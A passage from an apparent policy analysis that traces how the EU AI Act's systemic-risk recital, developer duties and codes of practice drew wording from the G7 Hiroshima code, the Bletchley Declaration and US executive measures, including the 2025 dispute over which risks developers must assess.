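| Self-copying | "'self-replicating' or training other models" | "self-replicate" | Same words as the EU text | None | None |
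| Bias | "harmful bias and discrimination" | "bias and discrimination" | Same words as the EU text | None | "bias mitigation" |
| Disinformation and privacy | "facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | None | Same words as the EU text | None | "disinformation"; "privacy" |
| Chain reaction | "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | None | Same words as the EU text | None | None |

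The order also had a second list (Federal Register, 2023), which named four subjects on which companies had to report any tests: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools "to influence real or virtual events". This list covers many of the same risks as the EU recital, but the wording is different throughout.

### Copying errors that point to the Hiroshima code

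The shared subjects prove little about copying. Shared mistakes are strong evidence of it because two people rarely make the same one independently, which is why scholars use them to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied.

In July 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would examine whether AI could lower the barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code has the same phrase without the comma after "design", which produces the meaningless "design acquisition". The EU text has the same error, which suggests that its wording came from the G7 code rather than the White House list.

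In the last item, on the chain reaction, the G7 and EU texts share 31 consecutive words, including another slip, the missing "of" in "an entire domain activity". The White House list has no counterpart to this item, or to those on critical infrastructure, disinformation and models that train other models. The G7 and EU texts also introduce the list with similar wording. The G7 asked developers to "devote attention" to these risks, and the EU text refers to "the need to devote attention" to them.

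The White House list is therefore an indirect source for the EU text. Five of the G7's seven items expand on it, and its phrase "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" passed unchanged through the G7 code into the EU text.

The overlap is too large to be a coincidence. A common source is harder to rule out, because the European Commission took part in both negotiations and could have reused an unpublished draft. But the drafters attributed the list to "international approaches", and the G7 had published its code five weeks earlier. This is about as close as a comparison of texts can come to proving that the list came from the G7 code.

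It is much less certain that the ideas came from outside the EU. Nobody has documented who proposed the items that the G7 added to the American list, and EU officials may have suggested some of them. "Domain activity" looks like a literal translation of the French *domaine d'activité*, so an official from France, Canada or the Commission may have written it, though this is only a guess. If the Commission proposed the item on chain reactions, the AI Act repeats an idea that came from the EU.

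The drafters may have chosen the list because it was easy to agree on. France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding duties for foundation models, but their leaders had already endorsed every item in the G7's version. No negotiator has confirmed this explanation.

### Phrases from Bletchley and the American order

The first item in the EU list, on misuse and control, has no counterpart in the G7 list. It shares the fourteen-word phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" with the Bletchley Declaration. The US order's phrase about models evading human control is quite different. The declaration, which the EU and Spain had both agreed to, is almost certainly the source.

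The EU drafters may also have drawn on the sentence just before this one in the UK government's text of the declaration, which defines frontier AI partly as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU text defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general purpose AI models". The EU drafters probably had the whole paragraph in front of them, since they copied the next sentence, though two drafters could have arrived at such a short phrase separately. The definition matters more than the list, because it helps determine which developers have the heavier duties.

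Executive Order 14110 almost certainly supplied the EU's definition of a floating-point operation, though not the list of risks. The order defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" and then explains what such numbers are. The EU definition is identical for 35 consecutive words. Both could have come from an older technical glossary, but the order is the more likely source because it was five weeks old and also used the term to set a compute threshold.

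The EU article on the compute threshold copies nothing from the order, but this definition suggests that at least one drafter had the order at hand. If so, they would have known the American figure of 10^26 and chosen a lower one, though the definition doesn't show why.

### What the drafters changed

The EU drafters shortened the G7's list. They left out a remark that offensive cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence, a reference to "non-state actors" acquiring weapons, and a warning that AI could lead to breaches of privacy and data protection law. That warning would have been redundant, since such breaches are already illegal in the EU.

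They also had to remove the word "systems", because the G7 code is about "advanced AI systems", while the compromise put these duties on the developers of models. In the item on cyberattacks, the drafter also deleted "which" by mistake, so the G7's "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery" became "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

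The first sentence of the recital is closer to the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 than to the G7 code. That act requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections and public security. The recital uses nearly the same wording for democratic processes and public security, and also mentions illegal content. The term "systemic risk" probably came from the Digital Services Act too. It appears once in the G7 code, without a definition.

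The G7 contributed a more specific account of the dangers. Parliament's position of June 2023 had required developers to consider broad values such as health, fundamental rights and democracy. The G7 list describes particular ways a model could cause harm, some of which, such as self-replication, have little to do with how a customer uses a product.

The passage became recital 110 of the final Act. The European Commission's *Recital 110* keeps all eight items and shows only light editing. "Devote attention" became "pay attention", which removed one trace of the G7 code. The editors cut "otherwise harmful" from the example of "illegal, false, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful content", perhaps because "harmful" could cover a lot of lawful speech. They corrected "it's access to tools" but missed "design acquisition", "domain activity" and the missing "which", so all three errors are now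 in the Official Journal's English text.

A more substantive change replaced "and" with "or" in the definition of systemic risk. In the December draft, the risk had to have a significant impact on the market because of the model's reach, "and" foreseeable negative effects on health, security, rights or society. Article 3 of the Act uses "or" instead. A model with few customers that could help someone make a pathogen would have fitted the draft definition badly, but it fits the final one because its possible effects are enough.

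### The legal force of recital 110

A recital explains why lawmakers adopted a rule and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duties. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions.

A developer that never tests its model for self-replication may break Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. It would not break recital 110, but if the case went to court, the Commission could cite the recital as evidence that lawmakers had the danger of self-replication in mind. The developer could reply that the recital only reports what others had identified, and that a risk must still meet the definition in Article 3.

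The list also matters because Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organises codes of practice. The Act doesn't specify which approaches these are, and only Recital 110 describes their content in any detail, so the experts who wrote the first code had good reason to start there.

### The dispute over optional risks in 2025

The experts presented their third draft on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Developers who followed the code would always have to assess the four risks on the draft's first list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A second list, for "potential consideration", included risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination.

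This was a retreat from earlier drafts. Fortune found that the first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and that the second replaced it with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. Both drafts included large-scale discrimination.

For each risk on the first list, a developer had to define levels of severity and identify one it would consider unacceptable. It also had to describe how it would decide not to release a model that its safeguards could not make acceptable. These requirements did not automatically apply to discrimination.

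The drafters based their reasoning on the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Small and old models can also discriminate, so on a narrow reading, discrimination is not specific to the most capable models. The drafters added that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, were better suited to addressing these risks.

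*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a brief from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, answered that the other laws leave gaps. The Act's protections for fundamental rights mostly bind companies that build or use finished systems, and those companies often cannot change the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. These are good objections, because a company that sells access to a model but runs no large platform could fall outside most of the rules the drafters pointed to.

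CDT also used the reference to international approaches to argue against the draft. Recital 110 includes bias and privacy among the risks that such approaches had identified, so CDT argued that leaving them optional would make the EU code "an outlier at global level". Campaigners were now using the G7's list to argue for stricter rules, eighteen months after Google had cited international approaches in October 2023 to argue for lighter ones.

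On 25 March, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Carme Artigas and five other negotiators of the Act sent their protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Dragoș Tudorache did not sign it. In a footnote, the negotiators quoted recital 110, including two of the G7's items, one on bias and discrimination and the other on disinformation and privacy.

The negotiators argued that the draft had confused two questions. The first is whether a model is powerful or widespread enough to count as having systemic risk, which under the law depends on its capabilities, computing power and reach. The second is what its developer must then assess. They argued that once a model meets the first test, its developer must assess all the kinds of harm in the definition, including harm to fundamental rights, and need not show that each one stems from the model's most advanced capabilities.

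Their letter is strong evidence of what the negotiators had wanted in 2023, because its signatories came from the Council's side as well as from four political groups in Parliament. It is weaker as an interpretation of the law, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the definition of the risk itself, not only in the test for classifying models. The negotiators had agreed to those words, and a recital cannot remove them. The letter also does not mention the G7, so it does not help show how the list got into the Act.

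Their description of the new treatment of these risks as "entirely voluntary" was slightly too strong. According to CDT, developers still had to consider any reasonably foreseeable risks on the second list, but only had to select those they judged specific to high-impact capabilities. In practice, this could differ little from a voluntary approach, because developers would make that judgement themselves.

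The draft also had critics who wanted a shorter first list. *EU AI Act* (2025), a response from Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, accepted only cyberattacks as a risk that developers could measure properly. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and argued that small developers of open models could not show that they had assessed such risks adequately. Hugging Face stood to benefit from light duties for these developers. Its point about measurement was reasonable for early 2025, but if a severe risk is hard to measure, that is also a reason to require research into it.

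Benifei met the experts at the AI Office on the day of the letter and was optimistic afterwards. "I think the issues we raised have been considered," he told Fortune. He suspected that pressure from the Trump administration had contributed to the changes, though he offered no direct evidence. Marietje Schaake, one of the experts drafting the code, welcomed the letter's suggestions but did not promise any specific change.

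### The risks in the final code

The same four risks remained compulsory in the final version of 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that they had chosen these risks "taking into account international approaches", and they explicitly cited recital 110.

| Item in recital 110 | Place in the 2025 code |
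|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | Loss of control is compulsory; misuse features in the other three compulsory risks |
| Weapons | Compulsory |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory |
| Use of tools and critical infrastructure | Possible source of risk; attacks on critical infrastructure fall under cyberattacks |
| Self-copying and training other models | Part of loss of control |
| Bias and discrimination | Example of a risk to consider |
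| Disinformation and privacy | Large-scale manipulation is compulsory; false content and privacy are examples to consider |
| Chain reaction | Characteristic that can contribute to a systemic risk |

Some of the wording survived too. Developers must assess whether a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry" for people who want weapons. That phrase came from the White House list, by way of the G7 code and recital 110. The section on loss of control refers to "misalignment with human intent", as the Bletchley Declaration did in similar terms.

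But by 2025, the G7 list was only one of several international sources. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had also led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, was lead author on the July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. They would probably have included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control even without the recital.

Samwald and colleagues set out a procedure for all other risks. A developer must list possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the environment. It then analyses each risk and decides which are systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise distinguishes the four risks that developers must always assess from the others they are expected to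 identify.

This gave the negotiators part of what they had asked for. Developers who follow the code have to consider discrimination, but they may conclude that it is not a systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) found that the four compulsory risks refer to fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under harmful manipulation. The legal scholar Samuel Carey has made the broader criticism that the Act leaves key decisions about what counts as a systemic risk to private actors.

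If a developer found that its newest model rated job applicants lower when they wrote in a regional dialect, it would have to list discrimination as a possible risk. If its older and weaker models did the same, the developer could decide that the problem was not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it, which it could not do with the risk of biological weapons.

Such a decision would not always be safe. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were also more prejudiced against it, which suggests that some forms of discrimination grow with capability. If the Commission disputed the developer's decision under Article 55, it could cite such evidence together with recital 110, which lists bias and discrimination alongside biological weapons.

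## Duties for the most capable models compared with the American and G7 lists

A developer whose model had systemic risk, usually because of the computation used to train it, would have had six extra duties under the negotiators' text of 6 December 2023. Article D of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* required the developer to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools
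- conduct and document adversarial testing, the EU's term for red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity
- track and report the model's energy consumption

Most of these duties have a counterpart in the Hiroshima code, the White House commitments or Executive Order 14110. But European Parliament drafts already contained five of the six before companies made the White House commitments on 21 July. The sixth, adversarial testing, entered the EU's drafts later.

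| Duty in Article D | Hiroshima code | White House commitments | Executive Order 14110 | Earliest known EU draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Reporting of red-team results only | April 2023 |
| Adversarial testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Reporting of results | October 2023 |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Voluntary | Voluntary, mainly through red-teaming and research | Reporting of measures taken | April 2023, for foreseeable risks in general |
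| Incident reporting | Voluntary | Voluntary sharing of information about risks | Absent | April 2023 |
| Cybersecurity | Voluntary | Voluntary | Reporting of protections | April 2023 |
| Energy reporting | Absent | Absent | Absent | May 2023, as sustainability standards |

The order's entries are the only binding ones outside the EU, and they are all duties to report.

### Five duties that began in Parliament

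*Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), a working draft of Parliament's position dated 14 April, would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and to achieve appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity. They would have had to assess both through "model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts" and extensive testing. A developer that discovered a serious incident would have had to notify the national authority "without undue delay".

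The draft went further than anything the EU later adopted. It would have required developers to collect a copy of an identification document from each business that built on their model, and to carry out random checks on how these businesses used it. The European Parliament's June position dropped these customer checks and the duty to report incidents.

Incident reporting was back in the draft that the Spanish presidency sent to the national ambassadors on 28 November. In the meantime, the G7 had asked developers to report incidents, and Ursula von der Leyen had called at Bletchley for routine incident reporting. Either could have prompted its return, but Article 62 of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The negotiators only had to extend that duty to models.

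The wording on evaluation has a clearer history. A note of 17 October from the presidency of the Council of the EU called for "model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". The same phrase is in the drafts of 28 November and 6 December and in the final Act. Since the note predates both the G7 code and the order, the phrase cannot have come from either published text.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks also came from Parliament, whose version covered all foundation models and a broad range of foreseeable risks. Article D narrowed the duty to models with systemic risk and covered only systemic risks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likewise traces the agreement to EU sources: its substance to Parliament's position, and much of its structure to the Council's approach and the EU's laws on digital services and markets.

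The basic cybersecurity duty predates the three outside texts, but they may have influenced its scope. Parliament had already treated cybersecurity as one quality of a well-designed model, alongside performance and predictability. Article D also covered the model's physical infrastructure, such as the computers that store it. Protecting that infrastructure matters most when someone might steal the weights, and all three outside texts emphasise this kind of protection. The presidency's October note did not list cybersecurity among developers' duties, and the reference to physical infrastructure had appeared by 28 November.

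Energy reporting does not appear in the American or G7 texts. According to Inside Privacy, the text that Parliament's committees agreed in May required foundation models to meet a range of sustainability standards. Parliament's June position also required developers to design models so that their energy use could be measured and logged.

### Red-teaming and audits in the Spanish drafts

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is the duty that most plausibly came from an American source. Parliament's June position called for extensive testing but did not mention red-teaming. In July, seven companies promised the White House internal and external red-teaming. The presidency's October note then proposed internal red-teaming for all foundation models and regular external red-teaming for the "very capable" ones.

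The presidency could have learned about red-teaming from the White House text. The dates fit, and both texts combine tests by a company's own staff with tests by outsiders. But red-teaming was already common among leading developers, and OpenAI had used outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March. The presidency could also have learned about it from the companies or from researchers, and its wording does not show which. The only precedent it named for its scheme of "vetted red-testers" was the EU's own Digital Services Act.

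The October note came before the published order and G7 code, so they cannot be the source of the idea. The start-ups that joined the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October complained that the external process was unclear, but they accepted internal red-teaming for every foundation model.

Under the October note, the AI Office would also have organised regular checks of very capable models by independent auditors or researchers once the models were on the market. These checks would have covered only compliance with the transparency duties, so an auditor could have confirmed that a developer had documented its tests without judging whether the model was safe.

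The presidency turned these ideas into draft law in a text of 5 November. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the draft required developers of the most powerful models to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Registration came from Parliament's position, and the other two duties came from the October note. The presidency wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

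Two days later, the presidency proposed rules for supervision. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams". The presidency's proposal would have let the Commission demand access to a model, order a developer to comply and impose sanctions. The Commission could also have delegated audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*.

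The main duties in the November drafts were already in either the October note or Parliament's position, so the drafts were less of a response to the American order and the G7 code than their timing suggests. A letter from researchers and civil society groups supporting the proposal, summarised in the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, described it as "refining the European Parliament's cross-party position". The letter mentioned the code and the order only as part of a growing number of efforts elsewhere.

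### How the duties changed in the last weeks

Opposition from France, Germany and Italy weakened these proposals. On 19 November, the Commission presented a text with non-binding codes of practice, model cards for all general-purpose models and extra monitoring for those with systemic risk. Taylor Wessing noted that the text did not mention sanctions.

The EU Council presidency's note of 28 November described its compromise as containing "only very limited obligations". Developers of models with systemic risk had to assess and mitigate the risks, report incidents, provide cybersecurity and help the Commission with codes of practice. They did not have to red-team their models. An annex called for all developers to describe any adversarial testing in their technical documentation "where applicable", so a developer that had done none would have had nothing to describe. On red-teaming, the EU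 draft was as weak as the American order's interim rule.

By 6 December, negotiators had made four changes to the list in Article D:

| Duty | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | No duty to test | Models with systemic risk |
| Energy reporting | Possible subject for codes of practice | Models with systemic risk |
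| Helping with codes of practice | Models with systemic risk | No longer a separate duty |

The second and third changes match demands that, according to Agence Europe, Parliament's negotiators had made at the technical meeting on 27 November. Parliament's pressure therefore explains the return of adversarial testing better than the US order does, because the order had already been public for four weeks when the presidency left that duty out.

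The EU compromise did not require external testing, although the Hiroshima code called for it. Article D did not specify who should test a model, and the annex allowed "internal and/or external" testing.

The draft of 28 November is also evidence of American influence on the compute threshold. It used the order's figure of 10^26 FLOP and already contained the order's definition of a floating-point operation. Its drafters therefore probably took the number from the order rather than from the July 2023 paper on frontier AI, which would not account for the shared definition. Negotiators lowered the threshold tenfold within eight days. Parliament had already proposed counting compute in its April draft, which instructed the future AI Office to set thresholds for "large training runs" and monitor them.

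### The Stanford proposal of 1 December

On 1 December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a two-tier proposal as a compromise for the negotiators. The center said the proposal's requirements drew "direct inspiration" from Parliament's position, the G7 code, the American order and scientific research.

All developers would have had to register their models and publish a transparency report covering topics including training data, computing power, capabilities and risks. CRFM took most of these items from Parliament's position, with small changes. It judged that nearly all would cost developers very little, because companies already collected the information for their own use. It expected "some cost" for describing data sources, summarising the data and explaining how the developer had dealt with each risk. These estimates excluded legal staff, who could be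 a large expense for a company worried about copyright claims.

Developers of "high-impact" models would have had further duties, including cybersecurity, internal red-teaming, external audits and reports of harmful events. CRFM traced internal red-teaming to the US executive order, and external audits to the Spanish position and an academic paper. Its cybersecurity requirement copied the words "operational security measures for information security" from the G7 code.

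CRFM's proposal documents that CRFM borrowed from the American and G7 texts, but not that anyone else did. CRFM took internal red-teaming from the American order, but the Spanish presidency had proposed it before the order existed, so CRFM's account of its source does not establish where the EU duty came from.

Negotiators could have used CRFM's proposal. Between 28 November and 6 December they added adversarial testing and energy reporting, both of which CRFM had recommended. The wording on unknown energy use is particularly close. CRFM suggested that developers who did not know their energy use could provide information about their hardware instead, so that others could estimate it. The 6 December text allowed developers in the same position to use information about "computational resources".

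However, this is weak evidence because estimating energy use from computing resources is an obvious solution. Parliament had also demanded rules on testing and environmental impact four days before CRFM published its proposal. CRFM described its text as a middle way between the negotiators' positions, so some overlap was inevitable.

Article D did not require external audits or public reports on risk, which were among CRFM's more distinctive ideas. Negotiators also moved away from CRFM on how to choose the models in the top tier. CRFM wanted to measure a model's impact on society, for example by counting its customers. The draft of 28 November included such a test, which presumed that models with at least 10,000 business users in the EU belonged in the top tier. By 6 December, negotiators had removed the test from the classification article and kept it only as one of the criteria the Commission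 should consider when designating a model. The texts give little reason to think that CRFM's proposal changed the compromise.

### Copyright and training data

The clearest European additions are in Article C, which applied to all general-purpose models. Developers had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Neither duty has an American precedent, and the Hiroshima code has no provision for disclosing training content.

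The summary requirement came from Parliament, whose committees used the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" in their text of May 2023. The October note extended the duty from generative models to all foundation models, and from copyrighted material to training content in general. According to a recital in the December text, the summary should be broad rather than technical, for example by naming the main datasets and describing other sources in prose.

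The copyright policy is based on a 2019 EU directive that lets anyone copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, in which case they need permission. The recitals said that this requirement should apply wherever the training took place, so that no developer gained an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules. An American developer could therefore comply with the order, the White House commitments and American copyright law, and still break this part of the AI Act.

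*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) shows how unusual the EU's transparency rules were. It checked six policies against 100 pieces of information that a developer could disclose, and classed data, labour and computing power as "upstream" resources.

| Policy | Items covered out of 100 | Items on upstream resources | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
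| EU AI Act | 30 | 9 | The public, companies and government |
| Hiroshima code | 12 | 0 | The public |
| White House commitments | 7 | 0 | The public |
| Executive Order 14110 | 5 | 0 | Government |

These figures measure the range of information covered, not the strength of the duty. The order covered the fewest items, but it was binding. Bommasani and colleagues also found twelve items that only the AI Act covered, including energy use and the time a developer spent building the model. Such specific requirements are unlikely to have come from the American and G7 lists, which were shorter and vaguer.

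### What the EU left out

The EU text was weaker than the American and G7 texts in several respects, most of all in public reporting. In their White House commitments, companies promised to publish their safety evaluations, as far as this was responsible, along with a model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The G7 code called for similar reports. Under the EU text, developers had to give evaluation results to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and information about the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that built on it. The public would have received the summary of training content and a list of models with systemic risk, but no safety report.

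Suppose a developer's red team found that a new model was very good at breaking into computer networks. The EU text would have required the developer to document the finding and reduce the risk, but to hand over its documentation only if an authority asked. The American order would have required it to report the test result to the government without being asked. The presidency's October note was closer to the order, because it required developers to submit the results of external red-teaming to the AI Office.

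Unlike the order, the EU text also didn't require companies to report regularly on planned training and ownership of the model weights. They only had to give early notice that a model would cross the compute threshold.

Article D also omitted programmes to detect threats from a company's own employees and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, both of which appear in the G7 code and the White House commitments. A developer might need both to meet its general duties, but the EU text left that choice open. This could help where methods change quickly, though it gives an authority less to check.

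The White House and the G7 had also sought labelling of AI-generated content. The draft of 28 November included it among the duties of model developers. Negotiators kept this requirement but had moved it to another article by 6 December.

### Article 55 of the adopted Act

The European Parliament (2024) adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024. Article D became Article 55, which has four duties instead of six. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. They now report incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

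Adversarial testing became part of model evaluation, which changed little because developers must still conduct and document it "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A recital adds that the tests can be done internally or by independent outside testers, as appropriate. The presidency had proposed outside testing as a duty in October 2023, and it returned to the text as an option.

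Another recital almost certainly takes its wording from the G7 code. It suggests that developers protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets "such as through operational security measures for information security". The G7 code uses the same phrase with a nearly identical list. Both texts also call for security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". CRFM's proposal has part of the first phrase but lacks the second. The text of 6 December had no recital on cybersecurity, so the drafters probably added this one during the technical work after the deal. They used the G7's words to explain a duty that was already in the article.

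The final Act weakened the energy reporting duty most. Article 55 no longer requires developers to track and report consumption. Instead, an annex requires them to include known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, which authorities can request. This covers more models than Article D did, because it also applies to general-purpose models without systemic risk, except open-source ones. But developers can estimate consumption based on computing resources, and they do not have to publish the figure.

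## From the voluntary G7 code to the EU's codes of practice

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity and to assess systemic risks, but it does not specify how much security is adequate or what a proper assessment involves. The Act leaves most of these details to codes of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission brought such codes into the negotiation on 19 November 2023, twenty days after the G7 had published its own code for largely the same companies. The G7 code came early enough to have been the model, but the wording of the EU's article on codes suggests that it was modelled mainly on older EU laws.

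### The Commission's compromise of 19 November 2023

The Commission circulated its text on a Sunday, one day after the Franco-German-Italian non-paper. It did not publish the text at the time, so the main evidence of its contents comes from journalists and lawyers.

TIME, which saw the proposal, reported in *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* that the Commission kept two tiers but would have added only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. Kohn and van Neerven described the codes as practical guidelines, for example on how to write model cards, and also mentioned extra monitoring of models with systemic risk. The two accounts differ slightly on how much of the upper tier was still binding.

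TIME reported that the Commission had itself proposed a stricter two-tier approach and softened it because some governments objected. The new text combined the tiers the three governments rejected with the model cards and codes they wanted. The Commission had hardly enough time to draft a reply in the one day after the non-paper, but it probably already knew what the governments would accept because they had been objecting for more than a week.

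Neither account mentions a reference to the G7 code. The closest surviving version, the Council of the EU presidency's draft of 28 November, does not name the code in its articles on general-purpose models either. Under the draft, however, developers of models with systemic risk are to help the Commission prepare codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", a phrase that may already have been in the Commission's text.

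Members of Parliament discussed the proposal with officials from the Commission and the Council on 21 November. Two officials present told TIME that future talks would probably centre on it. Parliament was unlikely to accept it unchanged. A week earlier, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, had called it an "absolute no go" to require nothing of smaller models and perhaps transparency of bigger ones.

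### How Article E worked

By 6 December the codes had an article of their own, Article E of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. It set out the following procedure:

1. The AI Office encourages the drafting of a code. It may invite developers and national authorities to take part, while civil society and others may "support the process".
2. The code should cover the duties of model developers, including how detailed the summary of training content must be, which systemic risks exist and how to assess and manage them.
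3. The code should have clear objectives and, where appropriate, indicators for measuring progress. Participants report regularly to the Commission.
4. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether the code covers the legal duties, and publish their conclusion.
5. The Commission may approve the code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.
6. If no code is ready when the rules start to apply, or the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission may write rules itself.

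The Commission would use implementing acts for the last two steps, under the supervision of a committee of member states and without a new vote in Parliament.

A developer whose model has systemic risk could follow the code and use this as evidence that it had met its duties. But only compliance with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests from a standards body, would create a legal presumption that it had met them. The code was meant to serve until such a standard existed.

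The developer could also ignore the code, but it would still have to assess the risk. It would then have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" and obtain its approval. For example, it might use its own method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it would have to persuade the Commission that the method was good enough.

This was a different role from the one that France, Germany and Italy had wanted for codes. Agence Europe concluded after the deal that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over their attempt to replace rules with codes. Most of the change came in the last days:

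| | Draft of 28 November | Text of 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of following an approved code | Presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance | A way to demonstrate compliance |
| Developer outside the code | Other adequate means, including self-regulation or co-regulation | Other adequate means, for the Commission's approval | Other adequate means, for the Commission's assessment |
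| No adequate code | No special provision | Commission may write rules | Commission may write common rules |
| Who must consider "international approaches" | Developers of models with systemic risk, when helping with codes | AI Office | AI Office |

The second row shows how the G7 code lost a possible legal use in the EU. Under the draft of 28 November, a developer that stayed outside an approved EU code could have relied on "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments" instead, and could have argued that the Hiroshima code was one of them. The Commission might have rejected that argument because the G7's wording is so general. The negotiators removed the phrase within eight days.

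### What the G7 code lacks

The G7 code has no equivalent to the last three steps of Article E. No authority assesses whether a developer's measures are adequate, and no government can use the code to impose rules if voluntary action fails.

American consumer law might provide a limited substitute. Schildkraut and Millar (2023), in *The Illusion of International Consensus*, pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can punish deceptive practices. It had already sanctioned companies that broke their privacy policies, so it could perhaps do the same to companies that broke their commitments to the White House. The argument might also apply to a public promise to follow the G7 code. But the agency could only penalize companies that had made such a promise, which gives cautious companies a reason not to make one.

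According to Schildkraut and Millar, the EU wanted a G7 code that followed the requirements of the AI Act, and the United States resisted. They give no source for this, but it fits the American criticism of the draft Act that year. If they are right, the Commission was trying to use the G7 code to spread the EU's rules while the three governments were preparing to use it to oppose those rules. Some of what the EU later treated as an "international approach" could then have come from the EU itself.

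### What "international approaches" requires

The instruction to take "international approaches" into account remains in Article 56 of the Act, the successor to Article E. The duty is weak because the AI Office must consider relevant work from outside the EU but does not have to follow it, and the article has no rule for what to do when two texts conflict. For example, if the G7 recommended that developers pay outsiders who find flaws in their models, and the AI Office thought ordinary reporting channels were enough, it could consider the recommendation, reject it and still comply with Article 56.

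The negotiators almost certainly had the G7 code in mind, though perhaps not only that. They used the same phrase in the recital on systemic risks, followed by a list taken mostly from the G7. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also gives the Hiroshima code as its only example of an international approach. The analysis dates from shortly after the deal, so it is good evidence of how an informed reader understood the phrase at the time, though it does not come from inside the talks.

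CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* goes further and describes the AI Act as inspired by the G7 code. Laura Caroli, who wrote it, had worked on the negotiation as Benifei's adviser, so her view carries more weight than an outsider's. But "inspired" could mean only that the Act took its list of risks from the G7, which the wording already shows, and not that it also took the idea of codes of practice.

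Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested that a future EU code of practice under Article 56 could formally refer to the Hiroshima code or incorporate parts of it, which would make it easier for a company to follow the rules of several G7 countries at once. This would be lawful, but it would not help much with the hardest questions. For example, the G7 code does not specify how many tests are enough.

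The Spanish presidency expected the EU to influence international practice in turn. In its note of 28 November, it wrote that the AI Office would be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models, and would therefore become "an international reference point for AI governance".

### The older EU laws behind Article E

The Commission had used codes to regulate technology companies for years before the G7 wrote one. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists codes on hate speech, intellectual property, child safety and disinformation. It also describes two laws that give codes a legal role. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies can use an approved code to help show that they comply. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms can use codes to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can enforce the underlying duties.

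Article E copies from both laws. It begins like Article 45 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the Commission to "encourage and facilitate the drawing up" of codes at Union level. Both articles call for clear objectives, performance indicators and regular reports. Article E also repeats a whole sentence from Article 45, which says that indicators and reporting commitments must take account of "differences in size and capacity between different participants".

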